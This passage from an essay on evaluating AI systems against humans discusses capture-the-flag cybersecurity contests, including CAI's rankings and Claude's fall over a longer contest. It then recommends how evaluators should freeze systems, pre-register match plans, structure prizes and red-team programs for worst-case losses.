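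The best agent, CAI, finished 20th of 403 registered teams, in the top 5%. But only 158 teams solved anything, and among those it was in the top 13%. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), written by CAI's developers, reports that it was sixth overall during the first three hours, after which they paused it. All three descriptions are accurate but give quite different impressions of how CAI compares with people.

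The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, was larger and more varied, with 62 challenges and 8,129 registered human teams. CAI solved 20 challenges and came 859th, just outside the top 10% of registered teams and in the top 22% of the 3,994 that solved something. Palisade's three agents each solved between two and five. Their software wasn't designed to interact with other machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required, so in Firestone's terms their low scores are poor evidence of what the underlying models knew. Petrov and Volkov mention a security benchmark on which GPT-4o's reported success rate rose from 40% to 92% after five weeks of work on the software around the model.

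An AI's ranking can also depend on how long the contest lasts. Anthropic entered Claude in a 2025 competition among about 180 teams from technology companies. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

Hack The Box reports that 1,337 human-only teams and 156 AI-agent teams registered for its November 2025 contest, which had 36 challenges over 72 hours. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. So much of the overall advantage came from the weaker human entrants. One human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

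AI agents have improved greatly since then, so these scores no longer reflect their abilities. Human and AI results have also become harder to separate. In Hack The Box's 2026 competition, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents.

Even a perfect score in these contests would be weak evidence about dealings with people, because the challenges don't react. Nobody notices the intrusion, changes a password or sets a trap. A poker professional at least tries to work out what the program is doing. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) write that tests against active defenders cost much more and depend on the defenders' skill. They still consider such tests necessary because AI capabilities are now too advanced for the simpler settings.

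### What an evaluator should require

The system should stay fixed during the match. For a language model, the system includes the model, its instructions, its tools and the software around it. Developers who intend to keep updating the system in use can test it that way, but they should also enter a frozen copy. A frozen Libratus playing alongside the updated one could have shown what the nightly repairs contributed. The evaluator should also keep a working copy so that the system can be tested later, which is no longer possible with DeepNash.

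Before the first game, the evaluator should publish a plan that gives the number of games, the scoring method, any luck correction and the rules for excluding games. The plan should also state how small a difference would count as a tie and include enough games to detect a larger one. Under such a plan, Claudico's match could have ended in a human win or an inconclusive result, but not a tie. The plan would also have settled in advance whether the Generals.io program's record against shimatetsu could include games played after the original two months.

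Opponents in a test should know they are facing a program, have time to study it, and earn more if they beat it. The prize rules in Pittsburgh rewarded beating the program less than they appear to. In the Claudico match, bonuses depended on each player's lead over the last-place player. By Ganzfried's formula, if Li, one of the four players, had found a weakness worth 100,000 more chips and kept it secret, his prize would have risen by about $2,200. If he had shared it and all four had won 100,000 more, nobody's prize would have changed. Libratus's opponents shared their findings despite a similar rule, but an evaluator shouldn't have to rely on such cooperation. Paying the team for its combined score, with a bounty for each weakness that others can reproduce, would reward players for finding weaknesses and sharing them.

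A separate team should search for the program's worst-case losses by training attacking programs against it, with at least as much access as a real adversary could get. If the developers repair a weakness, the team should train a new attacker, because the old one's failure proves little. The team should report the largest loss it finds as a lower bound on the worst case, along with the computing power and access it used. These details matter most when the team finds no weakness, because that result is much stronger evidence after months of training than after an afternoon.
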